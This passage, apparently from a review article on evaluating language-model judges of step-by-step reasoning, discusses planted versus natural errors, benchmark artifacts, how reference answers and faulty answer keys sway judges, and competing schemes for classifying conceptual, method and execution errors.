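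Judges may also supply a missing premise themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives a naturally occurring example from a logic problem. The solver concluded that something was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, but never cited the rule connecting these facts. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it. This single example shows that the weakness isn't limited to planted omissions, but not how common it is.

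### People looking for planted errors

People also found omissions hard to detect. Park and colleagues showed each of 800 participants one explanation and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants reported an error in 39% of explanations with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 16% of those with no planted error. Participants were less likely to detect errors in explanations with a confident tone. They were online workers giving a quick judgement, so these rates are weak evidence of how well experts would do.

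The layout of a solution may also affect whether people find the error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to locate errors in solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Each person saw the same problem solved in six formats, some with one planted error and some without.

| Format | Planted step located | Correct traces flagged | Preferred overall |
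|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Short direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Most people preferred the format that presents a plan and then its execution, but it was one of the worst for locating errors. Participants rarely missed an error in an ordinary chain of thought.

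Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 30 responses. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% differ by roughly three responses, so the ranking by false alarms is very uncertain. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is more convincing, but seeing six solutions to one problem may have helped participants notice where one differed from the rest. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the results may not apply to long olympiad solutions.

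### Whether the results carry over to natural errors

PRMBench and ProcessBench rate some of the same judges very differently. On PRMBench's planted errors, o1-mini scored 68.8, GPT-4o 66.8 and QwQ-32B-Preview 63.6. On ProcessBench's natural errors, GPT-4o trailed o1-mini by 26 points and QwQ by 10. GPT-4o still beats QwQ on PRMBench (70.9 to 68.2) when redundancy and circularity are left out and only the four kinds of unsound step are counted. The two benchmarks also differ in task and scoring, and o1-mini was tested on only a sample of PRMBench. Even so, someone choosing between judges by PRMBench score could easily pick the one that is worse at locating natural errors.

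Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with how well PRMs chose the best of eight solutions, and found almost no correlation. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the seven PRMs' average results at choosing solutions differed by at most 2.4 points, which left little difference to predict.

Direct comparisons of planted and natural errors exist outside mathematical judging. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers that fail its checks. For error kinds that a language model checks, the system withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. It also withheld roughly a third to two fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it barely distinguished natural errors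 from correct answers.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to announce a mistake after a planted error, using a program that imitated the mistakes such models make. In four-digit multiplication, the trained Gemma model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Planting the wrong kinds of mistake is unlikely to explain this gap, because the program exactly reproduced 99% of the natural errors sampled from a version of Gemma 3 within 10,000 tries per case. In small sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model's recognition fell from 94% for planted errors to 8% for natural ones.

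This is probably because a model makes natural errors where it gives the wrong step a high probability, and it then tends to accept that step when checking. A program plants the same error at points where the model would have got it right. This suggests that planted errors will overstate a judge's accuracy most when the judge is closely related to the solver. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the natural errors came from near-copies of the models that checked them. The gap might be much smaller for a strong, unrelated judge.

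### Clues left by planting: an audit of agent logs

A judge can also score well by recognising signs of the editing. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such signs in benchmarks for identifying which step or agent caused an AI agent's run to fail. One such benchmark, Who&When Pro, plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue.

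Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on weighted word counts. It scored each step separately, without seeing the task or any other step, and picked the step with the highest score. Using only the agent's written reasoning, it found 100% of the planted errors in one agent system and 95% in another. On the first system, GPT-4.1 found 58.8% after reading the whole run. The classifier couldn't compare a claim with an earlier observation, so a perfect score on this benchmark doesn't require that kind of checking. (Some faulty steps may simply state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to recognise it.)

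Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures:

| Method | 108 planted failures | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in the current step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 have identical overall scores only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. If w is the share of planted failures, the classifier's lead is 17.6w − 34.5(1 − w) points, which is zero at w = 66%, almost exactly the share in AFTraj. The classifier would score higher than GPT-4.1 if that share were larger, and lower if it were smaller.

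Planting may not fully explain why the classifier's accuracy dropped from 65.7% on planted errors to 20.0% on natural ones. All the coding failures were planted, while most failures in general agent tasks were natural. Among the 68 failures in agent tasks, the gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which was within the margin of error of zero. In a larger set of agent failures, a step's wording helped identify planted errors beyond what its position, length and format revealed, but it gave no such help with natural ones.

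### The four tests and their use on solution benchmarks

From these cases Xu and Gao derive four tests. They need no new expert labels, so developers of solution benchmarks could run them too.

**Input restriction** tests whether part of the input is enough to predict the label. For a solution benchmark, one could train a word-count classifier on single steps, without the problem or the rest of the solution. C2-Faith and PRMBench would be good candidates because a language model rewrote their faulty steps and may have left a recognisable style. Position is another possible clue. In a 13-step C2-Faith solution, the planted error can be at only eight of the steps, so a guesser who knew the rule would be right 12.5% of the time instead of 7.7%. Some errors, such as 67 − 13 = 55, are visible in a single step, but a word-count classifier can't subtract, so if it finds them, it must be using some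 other clue.

**Cue following** tests whether a judge relies on a clue that accompanies the planted error. In one agent system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 points of accuracy, while the two ordinary prompted judges lost at most 9. With mathematical solutions, one could reword the planted step without changing its content and, as a control, reword a correct step in another copy. A judge that relies on style should do worse only when the planted step is reworded.

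**Residual accuracy** is the judge's accuracy on the items that the simple predictor gets wrong. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 failures (57%) that the word-count classifier missed, so it clearly had some ability that the classifier lacked. But it also missed 46 failures that the classifier found. On a solution benchmark, this test would show whether a judge can still locate errors when neither wording nor position reveals them.

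**Aggregation** may affect the ranking, through either the mixture of items or the choice of measure. In Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name all the faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only a completely correct set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Developers of solution benchmarks could report planted and natural errors separately, and break both down by error type and difficulty. Users could then weight the results to match the solutions they want to judge.

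## Experiments that change the reference a judge is given

Most pipelines that label errors show the judge the answer key. Theron, for example, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a reference solution and the final answer along with each solution to be checked. The prompt told the judge that a valid method different from the reference is not an error. A judge with the key can check the steps or compare the solver's final answer with the key, or do both. To find out how much the judge relies on each, researchers have kept the solutions the same and changed the reference.

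### What a key adds

Without an answer key, a judge may have to solve the problem itself before it can assess someone else's answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) builds a model of judging on this assumption, but limits it to questions with a single answer and no easy way to check part of the solution.

Giving a judge the answer key can make its marking of final answers much more accurate. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked answers to questions about solar-cell research. Its kappa with the true verdicts was 0.982 with the key and 0.557 without it. Without the key, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. This is an extreme case, because the answers depended on statistics from a research corpus, which the judge could not recompute.

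A reference also helps judges recognize when a polished proof is wrong. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. In 16 of the 20 cases where the reference material changed the score most, the proof was well presented but fundamentally wrong.

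A judge may treat any departure from the reference as a mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes this problem in judging summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. A judge given one good summary instead of the source article marked correct sentences as wrong, and scored no better (0.552) than a judge given neither (0.565). But on questions with one right answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Judging mathematics solutions has features of both tasks, since a problem usually has one right answer but many valid ways to reach it.

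### A reference that follows the solver's approach

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared giving the judge no reference, the dataset's reference solution, and a version of that solution rewritten to follow the solver's approach. The test data were VtG, a set of 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems, and 2,077 wrong solutions from PRM800K. The table gives exact localisation accuracy in per cent.

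| Judge | VtG: no reference | VtG: reference | VtG: rewritten | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
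| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random step | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |

The accuracies are a poor guide to current judges because these models all date from 2024 and the prompt asked for only a step number, so the judges could not work through the solution before answering. The differences between conditions are more informative, although a stronger judge might benefit less from the rewriting because it can work out the comparison for itself. Every solution contained an error, so the study does not measure false alarms.

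The judge model first produced the rewritten reference from the problem, the reference solution and the wrong solution, with instructions to correct the wrong solution and change only the parts that needed it. The counting problem from earlier shows why this helps. The solver got 51 because step 7 counts three numbers twice. A reference solution might instead use the fact that every block of 30 integers contains 16 suitable numbers, which gives 48 up to 90, and then add the remaining 6 to get 54. The judge can tell from this that 51 is wrong, but the reference shares no intermediate result with the solver's work. In a rewritten reference, steps 1 to 6 would match the solver's, and the first difference would be at the faulty step 7, which would read 10 + 6 − 3 = 13.

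On PRM800K, rewriting the reference mostly turned GPT-4o guesses that were one step off into exact matches. GPT-4o's guess was within one step of the first faulty step about 60% of the time with the ordinary reference and 61% with the rewritten one, calculated from the exact accuracies and the share of wrong guesses that were one step off.

The method fails when the rewriting model leaves the original error in place. Qwen2.5-Math-72B often did this, then added false steps so that the final answer would match the key. In the counting problem, this would mean keeping 10 + 6 = 16 and then writing 67 − 16 = 54. The rewritten reference then first differs from the original solution after the real error, which points the judge to the wrong step. When Srivatsa and colleagues checked samples by hand, about 70% of this model's rewritten solutions were correct, compared with at least 93% for each of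 the other models. Yet the model could solve the same problems on its own, and in one published example it got right the step it had failed to correct.

A pipeline can avoid rewriting when many reference solutions exist. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to olympiad problems from a forum, grouped similar ones and had the grader use the group closest to the solver's approach. Their grader also treats a contradiction with the reference as proof that the solver's step is wrong, so an error in the reference would lead to a wrong label.

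Giving judges a reference did not remove another bias, which depends on the type of error. Judges placed errors that came from misreading the question much later than they occurred, but their mistakes in locating calculation and unit errors showed no such drift. Srivatsa and colleagues did not test the cause. A likely one is that steps based on a misreading can still be valid algebra, so the judge has to compare them with the question to reject them, and it may notice nothing until a result looks wrong. Misreadings were the most common type of error in VtG, at 28.6% of solutions.

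Each judge also tried to solve the problems itself. Whether it solved a problem barely predicted whether it would locate the error in another solution to the same problem, with a correlation never above 0.14. This is weaker evidence against *Competence, Not Accuracy* than it seems, because the judges could write out their working when solving problems but not when judging solutions.

### What a true answer changed in the physics study

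Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of the final answer alone, without a worked solution. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, which gave 237 solutions. By the study's labels, 130 solutions are sound, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have the right answer despite a false step. Eight judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, assessed them under several conditions:

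| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole solution and right answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole solution and right answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Right answer revealed after a verdict without it | 0.783 | 0.418 |

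Giving the judges the right answer closed 44% of the gap between their balanced accuracy and a perfect score, but only 16% of the gap in localisation. On the 19 solutions where all the labellers chose the same step, localisation improved more, from 0.382 to 0.632, so uncertain labels don't account for the gain.

When given the answer, the judges also flagged a step after the true error more often, in 34.7% of the erroneous solutions compared with 20.9% without it. The share they missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. Late flags rose by 13.8 points, slightly more than exact ones, which rose by about 12. The judges may have worked backwards from a final answer that did not match the correct one, though the experiment does not establish this. In the counting problem, for example, a judge given the correct answer, 54, might object to "67 − 16 = 51" in step 8, although that subtraction is right and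 the mistake is in step 7.

Nearly all the extra detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299 on average. With the answer supplied, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of these solutions and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, although their balanced accuracies without it had been 0.528 and 0.844. On the 24 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, the share flagged changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). This is no evidence of a gain, and the sample is too small to establish a loss. The judges' prompt had included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

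A rule that never reads the reasoning does better than the average judge. It flags a solution if its final answer differs from the key and passes it otherwise. This catches 83 of the 107 erroneous solutions and raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is

(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888

The judges averaged 0.796 with the same information. If the key is right and every wrong answer comes from a labelled error, the rule scores (1 + w)/2, where w is the share of erroneous solutions with a wrong answer. If half of the erroneous solutions had reached the right answer, the rule would have scored 0.75. It cannot identify which step is faulty.

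### Certifying a wrong answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a paired experiment with seven of the judges, changing only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the reference was the solution's own wrong answer. Flagging fell by 0.659 compared with giving the true answer, and by 0.389 compared with giving no answer. For 50 sound solutions, the reference was a wrong answer that another solver had given to the same question, and flagging rose by 0.580.

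| Judge | Wrong answer certified, compared with true answer | Wrong answer certified, compared with no answer | Sound solutions, conflicting answer compared with true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.787 | −0.641 | +0.658 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.720 | −0.573 | +0.633 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.793 | −0.268 | +0.720 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.815 | −0.585 | +0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.744 | −0.244 | +0.720 |
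| Qwen3-32B | −0.561 | −0.232 | +0.458 |
| deepseek-v4flash | −0.195 | −0.183 | +0.208 |

A wrong reference answer misled even the strongest judges. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the erroneous solutions when the prompt gave no reference answer, but 19.2% when the prompt presented the solver's wrong answer as correct. The flagging rate of deepseek-v4flash changed least because it flags nearly every solution.

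Judges often missed errors they had already found when they were told that the solver's wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, a judge had correctly identified the faulty step without a reference answer. The judge passed the same solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when told that the wrong answer was correct.

On the sound solutions, the false answer produced 199 new flags, of which 165 (82.9%) placed the error at an interior step rather than the conclusion. This may be the most worrying result for anyone using such labels, because an alleged mistake in step 4 looks like a genuine finding, whereas a complaint that the final answer disagrees with the key would prompt a reader to check the key.

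Several of the same researchers had already found that judges follow false references when marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Claude Opus 4.5's average error was 12.0% of the available marks when it was given no solution, 6.5% when it was given the correct solution and 24.9% when it was given one with a deliberate mistake, such as a flipped sign. The prompt told the judges to mark strictly against the solution, so some of the extra error came from following that instruction.

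Judges do not always defer to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and counted a verdict as correct only if it followed the supplied reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random term of the same kind, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o evidently used its own knowledge to overrule false references. GPT-5 followed the reference at least 95% of the time.

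The two findings are compatible if a judge resists a false key only when it is confident of the true answer. Judges often have that confidence about well-known facts, but much less often about physics problems that even the best solvers get wrong. A judge would then be least likely to notice a wrong key on the hardest problems, where keys are most likely to be wrong.

### Faulty answer keys

False keys also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 faulty reference answers among 99, and those 16 were published keys from Humanity's Last Exam. They gave their judges corrected answers, which affected 14 of the 79 questions in the study. A pipeline that used the published keys would probably have benefited less from them.

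Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*, using expert review and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the question or the explanation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Defective answers were usually incorrect rather than vague or badly formatted. One physics answer key gave a negative value for a quantity that must be positive, because it mixed up three different energies. A judge relying on that key would have looked for a sign error in a correct derivation.

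Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on text-only questions where the researchers had changed the problem or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5%. Part of this rise may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since they used disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign of a faulty item. Reference solutions were less reliable than final answers. Among the questions that failed the first check, invalid explanations outnumbered valid ones, which matters for pipelines that give the judge the whole worked solution.

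Even when only a modest share of answer keys are wrong, many of a solver's recorded failures can be correct answers. Suppose that 16 of 100 keys are wrong and that a solver answers 65% of the questions correctly, whether or not the key is right. It will have about 35 real failures and about 10 correct answers that the keys mark as wrong, so nearly a quarter of its recorded failures are correct answers. If the solver improves to 90%, it will have 10 real failures and about 14 correct answers marked as wrong, and the share rises to 59%. A judge that takes the key as correct and is asked to find the first faulty step in these wrongly marked solutions is likely to report an error that isn't there.

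Theron excluded 32 of 3,873 solutions because the answer did not match the key but the judge found no faulty step. The filter is sensible, but it misses a faulty key whenever the key leads the judge to report an error in a correct solution. Theron's own check of 30 labels covered only solutions with wrong answers, so it did not test the 231 solutions in which the judge reported an error despite a right answer.

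### Whether a judge should trust the key

In the judges' defence, trusting a reliable key is rational, and Yeadon and colleagues accept this point. In their data, 45% of all solutions contain an error, but the rate is 16% among solutions with a right answer and 100% among those with a wrong one. A judge told that the answer is right should therefore consider an error less likely. When the researchers present a false answer as correct and a sound solution conflicts with it, the judge should conclude that there is an error somewhere, and the prompt then requires it to name a step.

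This reply works well for doubtful steps but less well for clear errors. A false equation is false whatever the final answer is, so a judge that has correctly identified one has little reason to withdraw the objection. In the 98 cases where judges passed a solution after locating its error exactly, some of the original labels may have been lucky guesses, but probably not most of them. The judges also retracted sound objections when the certificate was true. They first gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the right answer and could revise. Compared with a control in which they were only asked to reconsider, the share of flags they withdrew was 41 percentage points higher on sound solutions, where withdrawing was correct, but also 19 points higher on solutions with a right answer and a real error.

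Whether a judge's reliance on the answer key matters depends on how the judge is used. Accuracy measured with a key applies to labeling failures on problems with carefully checked keys, but not to checking reasoning on unsolved problems or finding flawed reasoning behind right answers.

### Which conditions to report

Yeadon and colleagues recommend that evaluations of reasoning checks include a condition without the answer, report localisation as well as detection, and separate the results for erroneous solutions with right and wrong answers. They also suggest repeating the test with a matching or conflicting false answer, which needs no new solutions or step labels. The size of the change in verdicts would show how much the judge depends on the answer key.

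Results with and without an answer key should also be reported separately. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a benchmark of failures in systems of several AI agents, uses the average of the two conditions as its standard figure. A developer either has the answer or doesn't, and the average doesn't show how well a judge performs in either case. For any result obtained with a key, the score of the rule that only compares final answers would be a useful baseline.

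For a labelling pipeline, the best compromise may be to ask the judge for a verdict, then reveal the reference answer and ask again. This order gave the highest localisation accuracy in the physics study. It requires a second call but produces two labels for each solution. If the judge finds no error at first but marks a step as faulty after being given the reference answer, someone should check that answer before accepting the label.

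## Defining conceptual, method and execution errors

Researchers sort errors by type mainly to find out what would have prevented them. A solver that believes something false needs the correct fact, while one that has merely slipped needs to check its work. Each category therefore has its own test:

- An error is conceptual if the solver relies on a false idea or fact, so that careful working would only reproduce the mistake.
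- It is a method error if the solver's ideas are sound but its approach cannot produce what the question asks for.
- It is an execution error if the approach would have given the right answer had the solver carried it out as stated.

The earlier problem was to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are multiples of 2 or 3 but not of 5, and the answer is 54. A solver makes a conceptual error if it takes "multiples of 2 or 3" to mean multiples of 6. It would then count 16, remove 30, 60 and 90, and answer 13. A solver makes a method error if it reasons that two thirds of all integers are multiples of 2 or 3 and four fifths of those are not multiples of 5, which gives 100 × 8/15, or about 53. Both proportions are right in the long run, but they can't give an exact count up to 100. A solver that writes 67 − 13 = 55 makes an execution error.

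### Background in mathematics education

Teachers classified pupils' errors long before language models existed. In the 1970s the Australian researcher Anne Newman interviewed pupils about word problems they had got wrong. She asked each pupil to read the question aloud, explain what it was asking, say how they would find the answer, do the working and write down the result. She classified each error by the first stage at which the pupil failed: reading, comprehension, transformation (turning the question into a mathematical operation), process skills or encoding (writing the answer in an acceptable form). If the pupil now solved the problem without help, she treated the original mistake as careless.

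Transformation errors roughly correspond to method errors, and process-skill errors to execution errors. Comprehension errors overlap with conceptual ones, though a pupil can misunderstand a sentence without having any false beliefs about mathematics. Reading and encoding errors have no counterpart among the three categories.

The idea of a conceptual error comes more from research on what pupils know. In the 1980s James Hiebert and Patricia Lefevre distinguished conceptual knowledge (facts that a learner has connected to one another) from procedural knowledge (notation and the rules for carrying out tasks). A gap in procedural knowledge differs from a slip. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will work out 52 − 37 as 25, and will get 63 − 28 wrong in the same way. The pupil is applying a faulty rule correctly, so checking the work with the same rule won't reveal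 the error. By the tests above, the error is conceptual, although many teachers would call it procedural.

### Six schemes compared

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, label pupils' errors in transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. Their codebook, from the tutoring company Third Space Learning, is the closest of the six to the three-way division. Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, classify 1,156 wrong answers from ten models on matrix problems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, classify wrong answers from 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory.

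In the 2026 version of *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues), engineering experts classified 137 wrong answers using six categories. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually sorted 583 wrong answers from Llama-3.3-70B into 21 classes.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts without any categories. A judge writes its own short label for the first major error in each failure, and a model then groups the labels. About 7,000 failures from 83 models produced 17 categories. The grouping model receives the labels and their frequencies but not the solutions, so it cannot recover a distinction that the labels leave out.

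| Scheme | Conceptual | Method | Execution | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Conceptual gap | Operator selection | Procedural slip | Uncertainty; numbers from another problem; not applicable |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No class | Method failure | Sign; arithmetic; miscopied step; misremembered value | Abandoned or invented working; misread matrix; truncation; format |
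| Liu and colleagues | Conceptual | Also "conceptual" | Calculation | Familiar result replacing the one required; instructions not followed |
| Gull and colleagues | Hallucination; setup; formula or principle | No separate class | Unit; sign; calculation | No error; incomplete |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Misremembered formulas; confused concepts | Inappropriate strategy | Arithmetic and algebra | Misread problem; miscopied answer; no error; most "logical" errors |
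| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Factual error; some logical errors | No separate class | Computation; counting; unit conversion | Missing element; misinterpretation; format; refusal |

Definitions of method errors vary most. Agarwal and colleagues use "method failure" only when the solver applies a wrong algorithm from the first step, so the label excludes a solver that starts well but switches to a hopeless approach in step 4. Liu and colleagues call an error conceptual if either the physics or the method is wrong. The same mistakes may therefore lead to a low count of method errors in one study and a high count of conceptual errors in another.

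Errors with formulas are just as hard to compare. Yoshida and colleagues divide them into three classes: 19 cases of misremembering a theorem or formula, 77 of applying a theorem inappropriately (often without meeting its conditions) and 14 of substituting the wrong values into a suitable one. They classify 32 of the 634 labels, or 5%, as errors of mathematical knowledge and conclude that such errors are infrequent. If the 77 inappropriate applications also counted as conceptual, the share would be 17%. A solver may ignore a theorem's conditions because of a gap in its knowledge or only because it fails to check them.

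### Errors outside the three categories

Misreading is the most common error that the three categories leave out. Yoshida and colleagues gave 185 labels, 29% of the total, to errors in understanding the problem, including 69 misread figures, tables or graphs and 53 ignored conditions. In another 37 cases the solver derived the right result and then copied it wrongly into the final answer. If labellers have to choose one of the three categories, they may call a misreading conceptual and a copying mistake an execution error, which would overstate how often the solver misunderstands concepts or miscalculates.

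Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the second most common error category was a missing required element, such as an answer to part of the question. A response with this error may contain no false statements. They studied failures from many kinds of task, however, so omissions may be rarer in mathematics.

Some solutions contain hardly any working to classify. On the largest matrices, 47.1% of the failures that Agarwal and colleagues labelled were abandoned or invented computations. When asked for the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, a model would typically set up the right equation, remark on its complexity, and then report results from a Python program it could not run. Its concepts and method were sound up to that point, and it did no calculation that could contain an execution error.

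As models improve, these leftover categories may matter more. In the stronger half of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, 31.5% of failures came from not following instructions, which includes correct solutions whose answers were not in the required box. Another 23.4% were "strong-prior" errors, in which the model gave a familiar result instead of the one the question required. For example, Kimi K3 derived the right expression for a charge and then rescaled it to match the usual textbook convention, which the question had ruled out. These two categories made up 55% of the stronger models' failures and 34% of the weaker models'.

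### Rules for choosing a label

Agarwal and colleagues label the earliest step that departs from the correct computation, while Liu and colleagues label the decisive cause of the wrong answer and ignore slips that don't affect it. In the opening rectangle example, the first error (counting each side only once in the perimeter) is conceptual, but the decisive one (4 × 6 = 28) is an execution error. A study that locates the first faulty step and then asks for the decisive cause may therefore label that step with the type of an error made in a different step.

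Many errors match more than one definition, so in most schemes the labeller checks the categories in a fixed order and chooses the first that fits. Gull and colleagues order them from most to least fundamental: hallucination, setup, formula, unit, sign and calculation. The false identity in the cosine solution from ProcessBench, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), lacks a minus sign. An expert following this order would reach "formula or principle" before "sign or direction" and label the error conceptual. If those two categories were swapped, the same expert would label it a sign error, which is an execution error.

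To settle such cases, Agarwal and colleagues require the judge to label any wrong value with the right magnitude a sign error. The solver replaced cos 208° with cos(−28°), which differs from it only in sign, so the cosine mistake would be a sign error whatever the solver believed. The rule makes labels consistent, but it doesn't distinguish a dropped minus sign from a false identity.

The order also determines which category doubtful cases fall into. In Liu and colleagues' judge prompt, "conceptual" comes last and covers everything the other categories don't. The judge has to choose one of the four, so it will tend to label an error with no clear explanation as conceptual. Gull and colleagues put calculation last, so doubtful cases could end up there instead, although their definition requires every earlier stage to be right.

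Yoshida and colleagues let a solution belong to several classes, which avoids forcing a choice but complicates the percentages. Their 583 solutions received 634 labels. The 135 arithmetic and algebra labels equal 23.2% of the number of solutions, which is the figure they report, or 21.3% of all labels. Because they divide by the number of solutions, the shares of all the classes add up to 109%. A solution with multiple labels may contain several errors or one error with several plausible explanations, and a study should record which.

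Some labelling schemes let annotators decline to assign an error type. In one tutoring transcript, the pupil correctly states that 6 divided by 2 is 3, begins the next division and then becomes inaudible. The human labellers chose "not applicable", but three language models all diagnosed a conceptual gap. In the study by Gull and colleagues, a majority of experts chose "no error" for 7 of the 137 supposedly wrong answers, either because the answer was right or because the question allowed it. Without that option, the experts would have had to invent an error type for each.

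### Hard cases

The cosine error has at least three plausible explanations. The solver may have been using the correct identity, cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and dropped the minus sign. It may have applied to cosine an identity that holds for sine, sin θ = sin(180° − θ). Or it may have started from the true statement it gave as justification, that cosine is symmetric about 180°, and derived the wrong formula from it. The justification is some evidence against a dropped sign, but the solver could have written it for a formula it had already got wrong.

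The same wrong step can also have different causes, as in a problem that Yoshida and colleagues use to illustrate the hardest level of algebra in their data. A car travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour over the round trip. The outward journey takes 2 hours and the round trip 240/45 = 5⅓ hours, so the return takes 3⅓ hours at 36 miles per hour. Suppose a solver instead writes (60 + x)/2 = 45 and answers 30. That equation could come from a solver who falsely believes that average speed is the mean of the two speeds, or from one who knows the definition but chose a shortcut that works only when both journeys take equal time.

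Applying four of the schemes' written rules to both errors gives these labels:

| Scheme | False cosine identity | Averaged speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Conceptual gap | Operator selection |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Sign error | Method failure |
| Liu and colleagues | Calculation if the judge sees a slip, otherwise conceptual | Conceptual |
| Gull and colleagues | Formula or principle | Formula or principle |

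Some of these labels are debatable, particularly "operator selection" for the speeds. But even labellers who understood the mathematics perfectly would still disagree, because the disagreement comes from the rules.

Even within one scheme, similar mistakes can end up in different categories. Liu and colleagues illustrate conceptual errors with a question about Feynman diagrams, in which lines connect points called vertices. An internal line has two ends and must count twice, but GPT-5.6-Luna counted the internal lines of one kind of particle only once. Their example of a calculation error also involves a factor of 2. GPT-5.6-Terra did not account for the unusual normalisation of a field, which made its value for the square of a particle's mass twice as large as it should be.

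GPT-5.6-Luna's error looks more like a slip than its label suggests. One equation earlier, the model had counted both ends of the internal lines for the other kind of particle, so it could evidently apply the rule. Similarly, in the earlier counting problem, the solver correctly subtracted the overlap between the multiples of 2 and 3, then counted 30, 60 and 90 twice three steps later. When a solver has used a rule correctly earlier in the trace, a later breach is more likely to be an execution error. Labellers could record such evidence alongside the error type.

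### What the written steps leave out

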